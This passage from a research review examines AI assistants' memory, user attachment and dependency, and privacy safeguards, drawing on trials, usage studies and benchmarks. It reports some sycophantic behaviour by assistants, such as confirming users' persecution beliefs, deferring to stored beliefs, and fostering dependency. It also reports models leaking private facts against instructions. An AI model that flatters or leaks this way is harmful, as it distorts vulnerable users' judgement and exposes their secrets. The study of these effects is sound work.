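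Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23.0% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that relationship-seeking models produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. The 23.0% is not the share of people who became dependent in any ordinary sense, because the main classification used only the direction of each change. A person who became slightly bored and slightly sadder counts the same as one who became miserable without the AI.

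This attachment did not measurably improve people's emotional health. Relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood a little straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. At the end of the month, emotional health differed between users of the two kinds of model by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy.

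That result compares one kind of AI with another, so it doesn't show whether talking to an AI is better than talking to nobody, or to a person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a trial in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

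### The effect of memory

In the memory condition, a second model summarised each conversation, noting facts, preferences, emotions and earlier advice. The software placed these summaries in the context window before the next session, with an instruction to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, people gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it.

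Memory still did much less than relationship-seeking, as the table shows. Except for the last row, the figures are points on 0–100 scales.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Memory compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | No clear effect |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.4 | No clear effect |
| How helpful the AI was | No clear effect | No clear effect |
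| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| Finding that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |
| Emotional and social health | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Kirk and colleagues report that memory improved some markers of attachment but had no effect on most. The two shifts in how people saw the AI are small but worth taking seriously, because an assistant that seems more like a friend could have more influence later, even if users don't enjoy it more now.

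One explanation for the weak results is that a friendly manner already makes users feel known. Among people whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated the AI as 13 points more personalised. Something similar may have happened in the persuasion experiments, where personal data added little to what a model could learn during the conversation. There may also have been little to remember. Participants had twenty sessions of five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total, on topics they picked from a menu.

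### Five days of advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind focused their trial on personalisation. The 992 people in their analysis spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking an AI for advice about their relationships. For one group, the AI had summaries of the earlier conversations, and for another it had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality. For the control group, the AI started afresh each day.

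People in every group felt closer to the AI as the days passed. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire profile and 4.16 with neither. Personalisation also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI in a test of over-reliance.

The researchers did find some differences in exploratory analyses, which they had not planned or corrected for the number of tests they ran. People in the memory group accepted somewhat more of the AI's *plausible* suggestions. They also disclosed more, with the number of personal details in their messages growing by about 0.25 a session, compared with 0.16 in the control group, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

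This fits the disclosure loop, but it is weak evidence because about one in 20 tests will look significant by chance when there are no real effects. Other exploratory results pointed the opposite way. The memory group ended the week less willing than the control group to agree that seeking advice or care from chatbots is acceptable.

Another result shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of memory. After the first session, before the AI had any earlier conversations to draw on, people in the memory group were less inclined to take its advice than people in the control group. The memory group's AI already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these may explain the difference. The instructions could also explain later differences between the groups.

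The trial's most worrying finding is that after five days, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The questionnaire group showed no such decline. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an AI drawing on survey answers seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. Memory was evidently not needed for the decline, since it also occurred in the control group. The trial had no group without AI, so the cause could even be the subject matter, since five days spent on difficult relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for help.

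*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human listeners. In two experiments, the researchers asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had asked for a person. In a separate 28-day study, preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal.

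### Why a trial can miss a small effect

Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of d = 0.30, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If memory raised closeness by that much, a randomly chosen person from the memory group would feel closer to the AI than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

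Two randomly assigned groups will differ slightly by chance even if the treatment does nothing. In a simple comparison of two groups of n people each, this difference is typically about √(2/n) standard deviations. The trial ended with about 330 people per group, which gives 0.078. By the usual convention, researchers call a result significant only if it is nearly twice that, or about 0.15. A true effect of 0.10 would therefore be significant only if chance raised the measured difference to about 0.15 or more.

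| True effect (d) | Chance that groups of 330 detect it |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 73% |
| 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 10% |

The real analysis was more complicated because it used repeated measurements and corrected for testing several outcomes, but the principle is the same. Kirk and colleagues' trial had about 1,000 people in each memory condition, so it was more likely to detect small effects. By the same calculation, it would still miss an effect of 0.10 about four times in ten.

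In the control group, closeness grew by 0.15 points a session. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points, with a margin of error from roughly −0.03 to +0.09. The data are therefore compatible with memory making closeness grow 50% faster, but also with memory slowing its growth. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that memory has no effect.

Small average effects can matter when a product has very many users. Suppose that 2% of users without memory pass some threshold of harmful dependency, and that dependency scores follow a bell curve. If memory raised everyone's score by d = 0.10, the share above the threshold would rise to about 2.5%. Among 100 million users, that would be about half a million more people. No trial has shown that memory does this, but trials of this size could not rule it out.

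### Time spent, voices and word games

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The researchers assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

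The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, without one causing the other.

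The study randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and both voices were associated with less dependence than text. However, that comparison is flawed because it adjusts for time spent with ChatGPT, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. If a voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjustment hides part of the harm.

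Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among people who discussed whatever they liked. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues found that personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with conversations about government policy. The different comparison groups may explain the apparent inconsistency.

Shi and colleagues' 28-day study is most likely a new analysis of the same people as Fang and colleagues' MIT and OpenAI trial, so the two studies are probably not independent. They have the same number of participants, the same three kinds of topic and some of the same researchers.

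In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play the New York Times's word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Neither of the previous trials had a group that did something other than talk to an AI. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

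Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued with their activity, and 65 people in each group replied. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing after the trial and 26 were still playing. In the chatbot group, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika and six were still using it.

For most people, three weeks with a companion did not create a habit. This is useful evidence because nobody was paying them to continue. But habit is not the same as dependency, and one of the six who stayed with Replika might be very upset to lose it. The participants had also joined a paid study rather than looking for a companion themselves. And with fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences in loneliness.

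Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had social and emotional conversations with an assistant and 60 used AI as they normally would. Over the five weeks, the first group became more attached to the assistant but not more dependent on it.

### Taking the AI away

The natural way to test for cognitive dependency is to give people help and then remove it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this with fraction problems in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, people worked through 12 problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. The group that had the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that had worked alone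 from the start solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The first experiment exaggerated the gap. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions to begin with.

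Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the help began. Among the 585 people they kept, the solve rate was 71% for those who had received help earlier and 77% for those who had not. The difference in skipping shrank to three percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse and gave up more often once the help was gone. The harm to performance therefore looks real but modest, and the evidence that people give up sooner is less consistent.

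How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the unaided group. The two groups of users had done about equally well on the first test. But they chose their own approach, so those who asked for answers may just have cared less about the task.

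Calling this a loss of skill would overstate the result. The unaided group had just practised 11 fraction problems and the AI group had practised fewer, so part of the gap is probably because the AI group learned less in the first place. Suddenly losing the AI may also have annoyed participants, who lost no money by skipping problems. Nobody tested them again a week later.

Longer studies in education have had similar results. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues found that help from GPT-4 during maths practice lowered high-school students' performance when they later worked without it, and that a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework performed worse for some time afterwards.

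None of these experiments appears to have varied the assistant's memory, which could help or hinder learning. An assistant that remembers that a student always forgets to find a common denominator could give her a hint at that step, but one that remembers that she likes quick answers could give her the solution before she has tried to work it out.

### Months of use, without pay

Paying participants keeps them in a trial, which helps the statistics but hides some of the behaviour that matters most. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour and kept about 90% of their participants to the end. Because the schedule was ten minutes a day, the trial could not show which people would have dropped the AI after two days if left to themselves, or which might have talked to it until three in the morning.

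The other limit of Kirk and colleagues' trial is its length. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that a chatbot with memory changes as it accumulates a history, so by the five-hundredth interaction it is meaningfully different from the chatbot the user met in the tenth. Participants in the trial had only about twenty interactions. If memory matters mainly once it holds years of someone's life, a four-week trial would find very little, as this one did. But that possibility isn't evidence that memory is harmful, and people may tire of an assistant that remembers them, as they tired of the relationship-seeking ones.

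Longer studies usually lack random assignment and lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) had both problems. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to question them again about a year later, but only 439 replied, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing 63%, but no adjustment can fully recover what happened to the people who didn't reply.

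Trials of ordinary volunteers also include few of the people most at risk. If people in an acute mental-health crisis made up 1% of users, a trial of 1,000 people would include only about ten of them, and researchers have good ethical reasons not to recruit people in crisis. De Freitas predicts that personalisation and repeated use will make people more susceptible to a companion that acts hurt when they try to leave. It would be hard to justify testing this prediction on someone who is already isolated.

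These trials barely examined practical dependency, the difficulty of leaving an assistant. The assistants gave advice and conversation but did not manage participants' email or hold their passwords, so participants had little to lose except company. A provider could test this more directly than a university can by leaving memory off for a random half of new users who agreed to take part, following both halves for a year, and then offering everyone an easy transfer to a rival. Comparing the share of each group that switched would measure how much memory keeps people from leaving.

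## Usage records and surveys of influence and reliance

Records of everyday use cover people whom the trials largely missed, such as those who talk to an assistant all night or in the middle of a crisis. But these people were not randomly assigned to groups, so the records are much better evidence of what happens in conversations than of why.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which supplied the data.

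A woman going through a difficult time might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulative. Claude could distort her beliefs by confirming that he is after hearing only her side. It could distort her value judgements by telling her to put self-protection ahead of talking to him, when she would normally do the reverse. It could distort her actions by drafting an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

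None of this is certain to hurt her. Her partner may really be manipulative, and she may never send the message. The researchers could not check, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. They also did not count a loss of skill as harm in itself, so the study provides little evidence about cognitive dependency.

To protect users' privacy, models did the reading:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with almost no bearing on the subject, such as requests for help with code.
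2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected would be mild, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would be severe.
3. Opus wrote a short description of how the user and Claude had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

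On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a weak test, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. The small model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

The table shows severe cases per million conversations, converted from the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study. One conversation can appear in several rows.

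| What Opus looked for | Severe cases | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 770 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | About 480 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 170 |
| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 | About 830 |
| Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 | 400 |
| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 300 | About 3,300 |

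Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. But rates this low are very sensitive to mistakes. If Opus wrongly rated just one in 2,600 harmless conversations as severe, half of the 770 cases in the first row would be errors.

The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. Someone who mostly asks Claude about her marriage therefore faces a much higher risk than average.

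Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about 480 per million, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 180 per million they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent messages Claude had drafted and then told it things like "it wasn't me". These figures could be too low, because a person who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seldom challenged the answers. Most cases are therefore hard to describe as manipulation, because people willingly handed over their judgement. The exceptions are conversations in which Claude enthusiastically agreed that a user was being persecuted or was a prophet, since such flattery can exploit a weakness even if nobody intended it to.

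The study cannot isolate the effect of memory, because it examined each conversation separately and did not compare users who had memory with users who did not. Some people in the study who treated Claude as a romantic partner kept their own "memory files", with anniversaries and a shared history, to preserve the relationship from one session to the next. Attachment can evidently lead people to seek memory, so the two could occur together even if memory did not cause attachment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembered a user's values might distort those values less.

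### Ratings and the trend over time

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and doing so shares its text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average.

Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, as one would expect if they did not know the beliefs were false.

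This is a problem for any provider that trains its models on users' ratings. But users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative answer, so this does not prove that people prefer to give up their judgement. The woman with the difficult partner might have liked Claude's sympathy just as much without the verdict on him.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program used in training that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to tempt it into taking over the user's judgement, then picked the replies that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement, which suggests that training with a preference model neither caused the problem nor would fix it.

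The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise followed the release of two new Claude models and also occurred within the riskiest topics. But the cause may be a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 of the others are complaints about simple errors. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

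### Figures from OpenAI and newer data from Anthropic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, as do 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI warns that finding enough real cases with its system means accepting some false alarms. In an invented example, 1,000 of every million users are unhealthily attached. The system finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000 users. The measured rate is then 0.15%, although the true rate is 0.1%, and nearly half of the flags are wrong.

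These figures cannot show whether ChatGPT or Claude has more dependent users, because OpenAI counts people and messages while Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose a million conversations come from 100,000 people who have ten each, and 400 of the conversations show severe reliance. Those 400 could come from 400 people who each show it once, or from 40 people who show it in all ten of their conversations.

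Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% sought advice on what users should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Only 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional, though others may have had one. Some said they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

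Both studies used Anthropic's models to evaluate Anthropic's product. The company published unflattering results, which counts in its favour, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the same data. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use its analysis tool to investigate their own questions, with roughly 250,000 conversations for each study. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. This suggests that only a small minority of people leave everything to Claude.

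The outside groups could not read the conversations either. A badly worded question can make the tool miscategorize conversations, and such errors are hard to catch. Some questions that worked well on WildChat, whose conversations the researchers could read, gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

### Questionnaires about dependence

Researchers often measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with a standard set of statements. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, tested whether such scales match what young adults mean by dependence. They questioned 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used chatbots at least weekly. Each described AI dependence in their own words and said whether it applied to them, and 74 said it did.

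Those 74 people typically disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and gave the lowest possible score to a statement about being emotionally dependent. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship. They mostly understood dependence as turning to a chatbot first, for almost anything, and handing over their learning and decisions. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not clearly longer. One programmer felt their coding skills had begun to fade, although the study did not test anyone's skills.

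The scales have some value, since people who called themselves dependent scored higher on many of the statements. But many of the statements are about distress, so they can miss cognitive dependency. People can also depend on something without thinking they depend on it too much, as most do with electricity. Researchers who counted only people who agreed with the standard statements could find almost no dependence in a group where a quarter say they are dependent.

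The one-quarter figure is not an estimate for young adults in general, because the researchers recruited participants through a paid research site and a newsletter for interns. Each participant also answered using their own definition.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale for emotional bonds with AI, tested on 673 users in China. Its 20 statements cover the feeling that the AI's care is real, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. A high score indicates a strong bond, but not necessarily a harmful one.

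The researchers based the scale on interviews with 52 people who already had an emotional connection with an AI. Of these, 33 described negative feelings about the AI becoming unavailable or losing its memory. The interviewers raised the subject by asking how people would feel if their whole chat history disappeared, so the figure does not represent users in general. The trials did not test this kind of loss. Adding memory for a month may do little to create attachment, but losing years of shared history could be very painful for someone already attached. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users also grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

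*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Donated conversations with companions

Conversations provide evidence that does not depend on self-reports. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded transcripts that were purely role-play, because a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's own. Five people labelled 114 transcripts for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, and separately for evidence of harm.

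At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Overreliance and harm often occurred together, but many people showed signs of overreliance without visible harm. A provider that treated every sign as an emergency would mostly interrupt people who were all right.

The 10.5% is more than a hundred times the rate of severe potential to distort beliefs in Claude conversations, but this does not show that companion apps are a hundred times more dangerous, because the two studies measured different problems. A donated transcript could also contain months of chat, and a single instance was enough for the transcript to count. People who donate their chats may also differ from other users, probably by having less to hide.

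### Why heavy use and distress can go together

Heavy use and loneliness may be linked in the MIT and OpenAI trial partly because distress leads people to use ChatGPT. The New York Times reports that the researchers also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users, but more responses do not by themselves show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought mental health support from it, compared with almost half of those in severe distress. The following example uses similar proportions and assumes that AI has no effect on anyone's distress.

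| Out of 1,000 AI users | Seek support from AI | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| In severe distress (100 people) | 48 | 52 |
| Not in severe distress (900 people) | 270 | 630 |
| Share in severe distress | 15% | 8% |

People who seek support from AI are twice as likely as others to be in severe distress, even though AI has harmed nobody. As in the trial, some other event, such as a break-up, could also cause both the distress and the search for support. Or distress could lead to heavy use, which then makes the distress worse.

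Self-reports may be inaccurate because people misremember how often they use a chatbot or play down a habit that embarrasses them. Someone who is miserable on the day of the survey may describe both her life and her chatbot use more gloomily, which would create a correlation even if neither had changed. People also cannot report an influence they have not noticed, and most book buyers did not notice when a chatbot promoted sponsored titles.

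Daily diaries would reduce errors of memory and let researchers see whether a person's bad days come before or after heavy use. Even then, a morning quarrel could cause both the chatting at noon and the low mood at night.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Nguyen and colleagues cite US surveys in which 4% of adults reported using chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts emotional or social use at 27% of online adults. These figures may all be right, because asking a chatbot how to apologise to a friend is a social use but not really companionship.

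### What users know about memory and want from it

Many people do not know how their conversations with an assistant can be used. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena their chats. Yet 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals.

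DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from such findings. PPC Land reports that the company ran the survey itself, using an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region. The exact percentages deserve some caution, but other researchers also found widespread confusion in interviews.

People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) often said they had no clear idea how an assistant's memory works. One was unsure whether the assistant had a memory at all, and one AI researcher had never used the feature. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that some people thought the purpose of processing data on their own device was to make the chatbot faster. Others feared that their intimate disclosures might appear in other people's chats if a model trained on their conversations.

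A person who does not know that a record exists has not agreed to it in any meaningful sense, which weakens the argument that users have accepted a long record in return for better help. Surveys about what people want are also harder to interpret, because respondents may misunderstand what the product does.

Interviews with AI companion users in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) suggest that many of their wishes concern both whether a companion keeps a memory and when it uses it. Users wanted the companion's use of memories to suit the situation and their mood, and they wanted control over what it stored and when it brought things up. One person asked for an iced drink on a hot day, and the companion reminded them to avoid anything cold. The stored preference may once have been accurate, but it conflicted with what the user had just said.

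## Safeguards on what is stored, inferred and done

Engineers can give users a say over what an assistant stores and when it brings that information up. Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has her agent book a work trip and email the details to her employer's travel coordinator. The agent knows about her illness, but her employer does not. Engineers could limit what the agent keeps about her, what others can infer from that information, where the computing happens or what the agent may do. These limits protect her from different risks, and most make the agent somewhat less useful.

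### Storing less

A fact that nobody stored can't turn up in an email, a court order or a stolen database. Users do have to repeat themselves, but this may matter less than it seems, because much of what people tell an assistant isn't useful later.

*Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on simulated histories of 20 users. One person might spend months planning a honeymoon and occasionally ask for a recipe, while another does the reverse. The software stored nothing from passing conversations. When it was given the correct labels for those conversations, it kept more of the useful memories, because trivial ones no longer filled its limited storage. When it had to identify them itself, the gains were small. The test did not measure privacy, but it suggests that privacy and usefulness do not always conflict.

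It is also hard to tell in advance which facts are sensitive, because facts that are harmless alone can reveal something private when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. Later, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. A filter that checked each conversation separately would find nothing to remove.

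The benchmark contains 288 invented cases of this kind. The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts. The rate was 22.9% when the model had the full history.

LangMem had the lowest leak rate mainly because it lost information, and the necessary facts reached the model in only 60% of attempts. When they did, the model gave the secret away about as often as it did with the worst system. The model completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any system, so a larger commercial model might behave quite differently.

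### Asking first and expiry dates

An assistant could ask before it stores anything. In Dash and colleagues' study, people with saved memories had about 32 each after at least 90 days of use, so asking about each one would not have been a great burden. This would be harder with OpenAI's newer memory, which keeps rewriting a summary and so has no separate entries to approve. The assistant could instead ask about whole subjects, such as whether it may remember anything about health.

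Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, criticises providers for turning memory on by default and explaining it poorly. But OpenAI leaves its newer memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and some regulated workplaces, so it evidently considers this practical for some customers.

Expiry dates limit how much a record can reveal years later. The benchmark by In and colleagues has a sensible rule that an assistant should keep a preference until it changes and the details of a project until the project ends. Under that rule, the agent could forget the woman's hotel booking when she gets home, but it would remember her diabetes indefinitely. Expiry therefore works better for removing clutter than for removing sensitive information. She could set a shorter limit for health information, but then she would have to mention her diabetes again before a trip on which it mattered.

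There seems to be little public testing of either design, and it is unclear how many people would read the questions before agreeing.

### Separate stores

A general assistant may hold all the information that is usually divided among a person's doctors, managers and friends. ChatGPT offers a partial remedy called project-only memory, which Ireri considers a promising design. Conversations inside a project can draw on one another but not on anything outside it, and outside conversations can't draw on the project. If the woman plans her trips in a work project that contains nothing about her health, the agent can't pass on her diagnosis from memory, but it also won't ask for a fridge for her insulin.

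Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues tested a milder form of separation in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). They left all the memories in the context window but grouped them under headings such as "health" and "employment". They compared this with a plain list and with a strict search that included only memories closely matching the question. The prompts came from *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to expose misuse of memory, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

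| How the model received the memories | Unrelated memories affected the answer | Model failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56% | 23% |
| Grouped under headings | About 47% | 21% |
| Close matches only | 24% | 71% |

Headings reduced leaks a little without making the model less useful. The strict search prevented many more leaks, but mostly by leaving out memories that the model needed. None of the ways of grouping memories reduced sycophancy much. With grouped memories, the model deferred to the user's stored beliefs in about 95% of the cases designed to provoke this, compared with 96.5% with the plain list.

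Subject headings also don't show who will read the answer. An assistant writing about a work trip should mention the user's diabetes to a doctor but not to a travel coordinator. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking which audience may receive a memory before passing it to the model.

### Showing, correcting and deleting memories

Below some answers, ChatGPT lists the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to them. Users can correct or delete a saved memory, or mark a source as irrelevant. The user whose assistant wrongly concluded that she no longer had a gluten allergy could find the mistaken note through such a list and correct it.

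OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped an answer. A memory can affect a reply without appearing in it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that could sometimes detect whether a particular memory was in the context window, even though the reply never discussed it. A complete list would have to include everything the model received, and few people would read it.

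Some controls are also easy to misunderstand. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something but deletes nothing. Disconnecting an email account stops future access but does not delete old conversations that used its contents. Even people who follow every instruction may not succeed in removing their information, since Jarin and colleagues found that all five assistants they tested still disclosed information after deletion.

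A better design would record which messages each note came from. When the user deleted a message, the software would delete every note based on it or rewrite those notes from the remaining messages. ChatGPT's list of sources suggests that OpenAI already keeps some of these links. Rewriting would take extra computing, but the user would lose only what she had chosen to delete.

Deleting stored data can't recall a sent email or remove what a model has already learned in training. It also does little for people who appear in what an AI system remembers about someone else. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points to the friends, relatives and contacts whose details Muse may remember and who have no settings to change.

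### The Attribution Shield

Memory controls work on messages that the provider has already received. Dash and colleagues designed a three-step safeguard, the Attribution Shield, to act before the user sends a message.

1. A model trained to imitate ChatGPT's memory predicts what ChatGPT would store from the message.
2. The tool warns the user if the predicted memory contains sensitive information.
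3. It suggests a version that asks for the same help without connecting the subject to the user. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers report that over 94% of rewritten queries prevented attribution, meaning that they did not tie the sensitive information to the user. However, the test only checked whether a rewritten query was less personal than the original. GPT-4o compared about 36 pairs and chose the rewritten version 94.4% of the time for one form of the tool and every time for another. A version that removed a woman's age but left her job and illness could have passed. With so few queries, the true rate for the first form could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 98%. The researchers also do not report whether ChatGPT stored fewer memories from the rewritten queries.

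To check that the rewritten queries were still useful, the researchers measured how close ChatGPT's new answers were in meaning to its original ones. This score mostly shows whether two texts cover the same subject. Two answers about quitting cannabis could score as very similar even if only one warned about a medicine the user takes. A small difference in wording, such as a missing "not", can also matter a lot to the user but have little effect on the score. Two of the researchers judged usefulness directly and thought the rewritten queries had preserved it in 87% to 91% of cases. By that count, roughly one in ten rewritten queries made the answer worse, and the people who asked the questions might have noticed other losses.

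The provider still knows which account sent the query. Even if the man in the earlier diabetes example had worded his questions about thirst, sleep, glasses and shoes impersonally, together they could still suggest the illness. The tool looks for personal statements, so it offers little protection against inferences drawn from many ordinary questions.

People may trust this kind of protection more than they should. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a study of 300 ChatGPT users in which safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements of data sharing more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. Someone who believes a tool has made her anonymous may disclose things she would otherwise keep private.

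### Processing on the device and confidential computing

If the memory and the model both run on the user's own device, the provider never receives the data, so its employees can't browse it and a court can't order the provider to hand it over. Talebirad and colleagues describe OpenClaw and NanoClaw, open-source agents that emphasise local control. They also cite evidence that small models are improving quickly, which should make local agents more useful.

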